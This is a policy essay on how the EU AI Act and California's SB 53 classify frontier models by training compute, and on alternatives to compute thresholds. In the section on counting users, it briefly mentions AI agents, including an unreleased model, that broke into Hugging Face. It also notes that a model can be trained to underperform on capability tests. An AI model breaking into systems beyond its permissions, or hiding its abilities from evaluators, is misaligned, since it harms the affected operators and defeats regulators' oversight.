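A fixed compute threshold becomes less likely to spare small firms as computation gets cheaper. Erben and colleagues put the cost of a 10^25 FLOP training run at about $7 million. Renting H100s at $2 an hour would bring it to about $14 million. A well-funded start-up can afford either. Erben and colleagues also cite an estimate that computation gets about 1.35 times cheaper each year, so a $7 million run would cost less than $3 million three years later. California's 10^26 threshold is more likely to spare small firms because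 reaching it costs ten times as much, but it too will become less likely to do so if the state leaves it unchanged for long.

### Better algorithms

Developers keep finding ways to get the same result from less computation, so a fixed threshold stands for a higher level of capability every year. Longterm Wiki, an online reference site, credits Epoch AI with an estimate that algorithmic efficiency doubles every 6 to 12 months. The compute needed for a given capability would then halve in the same time. Suppose a capability takes exactly 10^25 FLOP today:

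| Halving time | After 1 year | After 2 years | After 3 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 months | 5 × 10^24 | 2.5 × 10^24 | 1.3 × 10^24 |
| 9 months | 4 × 10^24 | 1.6 × 10^24 | 6.3 × 10^23 |
| 6 months | 2.5 × 10^24 | 6.3 × 10^23 | 1.6 × 10^23 |

If the compute needed for a given capability halves every nine months, it falls to a sixteenth after three years. The halving time is uncertain because measuring it at the frontier would require training enormous models with and without each improvement, which Erben and colleagues call prohibitively expensive. Breakthroughs also tend to come suddenly, so real progress is less smooth than the table shows.

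The drift matters most for dangerous capabilities. Suppose the first model that can guide a beginner through making a pathogen is trained with 2 × 10^26 FLOP. SB 53 would cover its developer. If the compute needed for a given ability halves every nine months, another company could train a model with the same ability on 10^26 FLOP nine months later, and SB 53 wouldn't cover that company. The compute needed would stay above the EU's threshold for a little over three years after the first model.

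The compute used in the largest training runs has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, according to Epoch AI. At that rate, it grows 125-fold in three years, so a threshold set at half the compute of the largest run would be only 1/250 of the largest run's compute three years later.

A fixed compute threshold therefore becomes too low for identifying the most advanced models and too high for identifying models with a given dangerous ability. The AI Act defines high-impact capabilities by comparison with the most advanced models, so its threshold should rise. SB 53 defines catastrophic risk by absolute amounts of harm, such as fifty deaths, which are just as serious when better models exist. This supports AB 1's lower threshold, even though SB 53 requires the officials who advise on its definitions each year to keep them focused on the frontier of AI development.

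Erben and colleagues would lower a threshold only as a last resort, because a lower number would cover many old models along with the few dangerous new ones. They also point out that society adapts. A model that finds flaws in software is less dangerous once defenders have used similar models to fix those flaws than when only attackers have it. This argument is stronger for cyberattacks than for biological weapons, where defenders can't install a patch.

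### Efficient models such as DeepSeek's

DeepSeek trained its V3 model, which has 37 billion active parameters, on 14.8 trillion tokens. By the usual formula, that took 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP, a third of the EU's threshold. DeepSeek built its reasoning model, R1, from V3. Erben and colleagues report that about 20% of R1's compute went into the later training that taught it to reason, which implies a total of roughly 4 × 10^24 FLOP. Neither model is on Epoch AI's list of models above 10^25 FLOP, though both competed with models that are. The Commission decided not to count a teacher model's training compute toward a distilled model's total, which makes it easier to build competitive models below the threshold.

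Defenders of compute thresholds reply that leading companies can use the same efficiency techniques with far more hardware. Companies have generally used efficiency gains to train larger models rather than to cut costs, so an efficient model usually trails the leaders. A compute threshold therefore works well for identifying the leaders, but it doesn't help with a follower that matches last year's leader, which is a problem if last year's leader was dangerous.

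Sara Hooker, a computer scientist, argued in 2024 that compute thresholds are shortsighted because smaller models increasingly outperform larger ones. In reply, Erben and colleagues also argue that the threshold doesn't have to catch everything, because the European Commission can designate a capable model trained with less than 10^25 FLOP.

That would be a good answer if the Commission used the power. But *EU Commission sets out priorities for AI Act implementation* (Bertuzzi, 2026) reports that an internal document from February 2026 put the criteria for designating systemic-risk models among the Commission's lower priorities. No designation has become public since. The answer doesn't apply in California, where nobody can designate a company.

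Erben and colleagues also write that compute thresholds would fail entirely if developers stopped pretraining larger models and instead made existing ones steadily more capable through later training that uses little compute. Capability would then keep rising while compute totals hardly changed. They saw no sign of this in 2025, when training runs were still getting larger.

### Compute spent while a model runs

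A model can often do better if it works longer on each problem, either by writing out a long chain of reasoning or by making many attempts and keeping the best one. Suppose a model finds a working attack on a piece of software in 5% of its attempts, and an attacker can test each one. Without any further training, 60 independent attempts would raise the chance of at least one success to 1 − 0.95^60, or about 95%.

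No compute threshold in the EU or California counts the compute a model uses when it runs. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) gives the example of a capability that needs 10^26 FLOP of training if the model answers in one pass, but perhaps only 10^24 if it can use enough compute when it runs. The second model's training compute would be a tenth of the EU's threshold and a hundredth of California's.

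Erben and colleagues leave run-time compute out of the threshold because customers, rather than developers, decide how much to use, but they do count it when a developer uses it during training. Their reasoning is weaker when the developer itself sells a version that uses more run-time compute. Still, a run-time threshold would be hard to design. A chatbot that answers a billion easy questions uses far more compute than an agent that spends a week on one attack, and nobody knows either total before release.

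It makes more sense to deal with the problem when testing the model. The Code of Practice requires testers to match the performance a relevant attacker could get from a model, which should include giving the model plenty of attempts and time. But this helps only with models already in the systemic-risk class.

Ansari rates twenty ways to monitor, verify or restrict what models do when they run. Fifteen rely on technology that commercial providers already use. None is adequate if the organisation running the model has the resources of a state, and most become less effective once people can run the model on their own computers. Ansari would keep training thresholds as a first screen and add such controls.

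### Stopping just below the threshold

A company that planned to use 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP could stop at 9.9 × 10^24 and avoid the presumption of systemic risk. It would lose a tenth of its compute and probably very little capability. A company planning to use 3 × 10^26 would have to cut its compute by 97%, which would make the model much less capable. Avoidance is therefore realistic only for models just above the threshold, which use the least compute in the class. This hardly matters if the threshold is meant to identify the leading developers.

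Epoch AI's list doesn't show whether companies have done this. It includes six models with estimated training compute between 1.0 and 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP, just above the threshold. But these models date from before the EU duties began in August 2025, so their developers had less reason to stay under it.

The effect on research methods may be more important. When a developer merges two models, the Commission adds their training compute together, although the merged model isn't twice as good. Distillation and low-compute fine-tuning add little to the total but can add a lot of capability. So companies near the threshold have a reason to prefer techniques that make compute a worse measure of capability.

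### How many models are above each threshold

Epoch AI lists 33 publicly known models that it estimates took at least 10^25 FLOP to train, and 22 more that it can't rule out. The list doesn't count fine-tuned versions separately. It stops around mid-2025, so the number of such models in December 2026 must be higher.

Only two models on the list, xAI's Grok-3 (4.6 × 10^26) and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 (1.5 × 10^26), have estimates above 10^26. Epoch calls the Claude Opus 4 figure speculative and thinks the true one is probably between 5 × 10^25 and 2 × 10^26. Epoch's summary of its findings adds Grok 4, at about 5 × 10^26, as the largest known training run. Eight of the 33 models, including OpenAI's o3 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, have no numerical estimate, so some of them might also be above 10^26.

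For later years there are only forecasts. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) extrapolated trends in investment, hardware and the number of models. GovAI's *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* made forecasts through the end of 2028.

| Threshold | Epoch AI's estimates, mid-2025 | Forecasts |
|---|---|---|
| 10^25 FLOP | 33, and 22 more possible | 103 to 306 by the end of 2028 |
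| 10^26 FLOP | 2, or 3 with Grok 4 | About 30 by the start of 2027; over 200 by the start of 2030 |

The forecast of 30 is uncertain. Epoch's cautious scenario gives about 10 models and its aggressive one about 80. Even the cautious scenario reaches 61 by 2030, so California's threshold will eventually have the same problem as the EU's.

Many of the 33 models are old. GPT-4, trained with an estimated 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP, came out in March 2023 and is weak by the standards of late 2026. The presumption still applies to such models unless their providers rebut it, which they are supposed to do when they notify the Commission. The Act's procedure for later reassessment covers only models that the Commission has designated. For old, weak models, the safety duties are mostly wasted effort for both the companies and the AI Office.

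A higher threshold would exclude them, but it could also exclude too many other models. If the EU had used 10^26 FLOP in mid-2025, the presumption would not have covered GPT-4.5, which had been released only a few months earlier and was trained with an estimated 6.4 × 10^25 FLOP.

### The EU's review of its threshold

Article 51(3), reproduced on ai-act-law.eu, requires the Commission to amend the threshold "when necessary" to reflect the state of the art, but the Commission can decide when that is. It makes the change by delegated act, which doesn't require a new law. The European Parliament and the member states' governments then have three months to object, and can extend that by another three.

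By July 2025, France and Germany were pressing for a higher threshold to ease the burden on local firms, according to *EU countries will soon be informed on updating 'systemic' AI model threshold* (Bertuzzi, 2025). The French company Mistral has two models on Epoch AI's list, with estimated training compute of 1.1 and 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP. A threshold of 10^26 would exclude both.

Yoshua Bengio, a Turing Award winner who helped lead the drafting of the Code's safety chapter, and other experts also supported a revision and wanted a rebuttal mechanism. The Act already lets providers rebut the presumption, so presumably they had an easier procedure in mind. The Commission planned to brief the member states on 18 September and preferred to keep the threshold separate from its broader simplification of EU digital law.

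In October 2025 the Joint Research Centre published six studies by outside experts. MLex's *EU publishes studies on AI models' capabilities, categorization, risk evaluation* (2025) lists their subjects:

- how to decide whether a model is general-purpose
- training compute thresholds
- how to identify high-impact capabilities
- the use of safety benchmarks in judging systemic risk
- a model's reach as a sign of systemic risk
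- when a change in behaviour turns a modified model into a new one.

The studies give their writers' opinions and don't bind the Commission. In the study on compute, Erben and colleagues recommended a threshold of 10^26 because 10^25 would cover too many models, including older ones that probably pose no systemic risk. They wanted regulators to review the threshold twice a year, looking at how many models it covered, how much recent models had improved and how fast algorithms were getting more efficient. They also leaned towards a permanent body of experts to monitor developments continuously, because companies can plan their releases around a fixed calendar.

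Frequent review is the more important part of this advice. If the largest runs grow fivefold each year, a tenfold increase in the threshold offsets only about 17 months of growth. If the Commission had raised the threshold to 10^26 in October 2025, then at that rate the new threshold would be as far below the largest runs by March 2027 as the old one was in October 2025.

Erben and colleagues also discuss a threshold that adjusts automatically, such as a tenth of the compute used in the largest known training run. With Grok 4 at 5 × 10^26 FLOP, the threshold would be 5 × 10^25. Epoch AI's forecast suggests that this would keep the class small. In its middle scenario, about 11 new models a year would use at least a tenth as much compute as the largest run by 2030. But companies would find it hard to plan, because a competitor's announcement could change their legal status. A leading company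 could also announce an enormous run partly to raise the threshold. And the threshold would rise with the largest run even as better algorithms made smaller models more dangerous.

The Commission's Digital Omnibus proposal of November 2025 did not change the training-compute threshold. CCIA, a lobby group whose members include Amazon, Apple and Google, complained that the proposal had missed a chance to raise an "outdated" threshold (Euronews, 2025). The final Omnibus of July 2026 did not change it either.

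According to LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026), a review of the threshold was still among the priorities in the internal document in which the Commission downgraded the designation criteria. This combination is odd because if the Commission raises the threshold, fewer models will enter the class automatically, and it will need designation more.

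Bertuzzi (2026), in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*, reports that by April 2026 the Commission still hadn't committed to updating the threshold, although tens of models were about to cross it and experts and governments had asked for an update. In November the AI Office gave the Act's Advisory Forum an overview of technological developments that covered capabilities, incidents and the automation of AI research. Uuk reports no announcement about the threshold at that meeting. As of early December 2026, the Commission does not appear to have proposed or adopted a delegated act.

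The one benefit of the delay is that the threshold still catches some capable models that 10^26 would leave out, which is useful while the Commission has no working system for designating them. But small European developers have to prepare for rules that may stop applying to them.

### Testing capabilities instead

*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* advised lawmakers to be ready to replace the metric as well as the threshold. The most direct replacement is testing what models can do. Tests could catch an efficient model like DeepSeek's, a small model that becomes dangerous with enough run-time compute, or a modified model that has lost its safeguards.

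The main obstacle to classifying models without a compute threshold is the staff time that testing takes. Regulators would have to test every general-purpose model or trust the developers' own scores. In May 2025 Epoch AI counted at least 324 models that were probably above 10^23 FLOP. If two evaluators spent 20 working days on each, testing them all would take 12,960 person-days. Stan reported that the AI Office's evaluation unit had 36 people in July 2026. Working 220 days a year, they would need more than a year and a half to test a list that was already out of date. Short automated benchmarks would take far less staff time but would reveal less about serious dangers.

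Tests also come late, and their results depend on how testers phrase the questions. A developer can train a model to do badly on them. Erben and colleagues suggest combining many benchmarks into one score, which is harder to manipulate, and standardizing the instructions for running them.

Training compute and benchmarks work better together than either does alone. A regulator could run a few quick benchmarks on models below the compute threshold and examine any that score surprisingly well for their compute. Erben and colleagues propose this check to catch developers who understate their compute. It would also find models that really are unusually efficient, which the Commission most needs to consider designating.

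### Counting users

A Joint Research Centre study proposes reach, the number of people using a model, as a key sign of systemic risk, according to CADE's *EU researchers propose reach as a new measure of systemic risk*. A compute threshold could easily miss a mediocre model that thousands of hospitals and payment companies depend on, but a user count would catch it. A user count would also suit harms that grow with audience size, such as voter manipulation.

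A test based on the number of users would miss a model that helps one small group make a weapon, and any model that a company hasn't released. The agents that broke into Hugging Face included an unreleased model.

Röttger, Hovy and colleagues (2025), who contributed to the study, aim for a minimal reporting burden. The burden should be low for a company that sells access through accounts, since it already counts its customers, but it could be very high for an open model, whose users needn't register with anyone. Röttger and colleagues present reach as a complement to compute and capability tests, which is sensible, because reach measures how far harm could spread but is a weak indicator of what the model can do.

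### Measuring research spending

Suppose a company spends $400 million a year on experiments, discovers a much better training method and uses only 5 × 10^24 FLOP to train its final model. The company would fall below the EU's threshold, because failed experiments don't count towards a model's compute. A test based on research spending would cover the company, possibly before it trained the model. AB 1 wouldn't cover it, because the bill uses spending only to sort companies that have already crossed its compute threshold.

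Accountants would do most of the ongoing work of applying a spending threshold. A company would have to separate its spending on frontier research from its other spending, and someone would have to decide whether to count salaries, failed experiments and the computers that serve customers. Erben and colleagues found no standard way to calculate the cost of even a single training run. Lawmakers would also have to keep adjusting the threshold as computation got cheaper. These problems are minor for very large companies, since no reasonable accounting method would bring $10 billion of AI spending below $100 million.

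A spending test is bad at catching companies that distil another company's model or fine-tune an open model to remove its safeguards, because they may spend very little.

### Regulating the company instead of the model

The more radical change would be to stop classifying models and instead impose duties on companies that cover all their frontier AI work. European discussion of this goes back at least to early 2025, when LexisNexis' *EU AI Act systemic-risk designations* (2025) considered "developer-focused governance" as an alternative to the compute test.

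Company-wide duties would cover unreleased models, experiments, and groups of agents that are dangerous together even if no single model is dangerous alone. They would also make some difficult questions less important, such as when a fine-tuned version counts as a new model. In the Hugging Face case, a regulator could ask whether OpenAI ran its tests safely without first establishing which model did the damage and whether it was on the market.

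Supervision would cost more per company, but there would be far fewer companies to supervise than models to classify. The Code's drafters expected its safety chapter to apply to 5 to 15 providers, while GovAI forecasts 103 to 306 models above 10^25 FLOP by the end of 2028. Supervisors could keep a permanent team at each company to learn how it works and follow all its models, much as banking supervisors do at large banks. Companies would face more intrusion, including into products that pose no serious risk.

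Lawmakers would still need a rule for choosing the companies. SB 53 uses compute to classify companies. Revenue is a poor measure of a company's AI work, and spending is hard to account for. A company-based law could cover any developer that met at least one of several tests, but a small company with a highly effective new method would probably meet none of them until its model was finished.

California could make this change by amending SB 53. It would take more work in the EU, where Parliament and the member states would have to amend the AI Act, because a delegated act can change the threshold but can't change Article 51 to classify companies.
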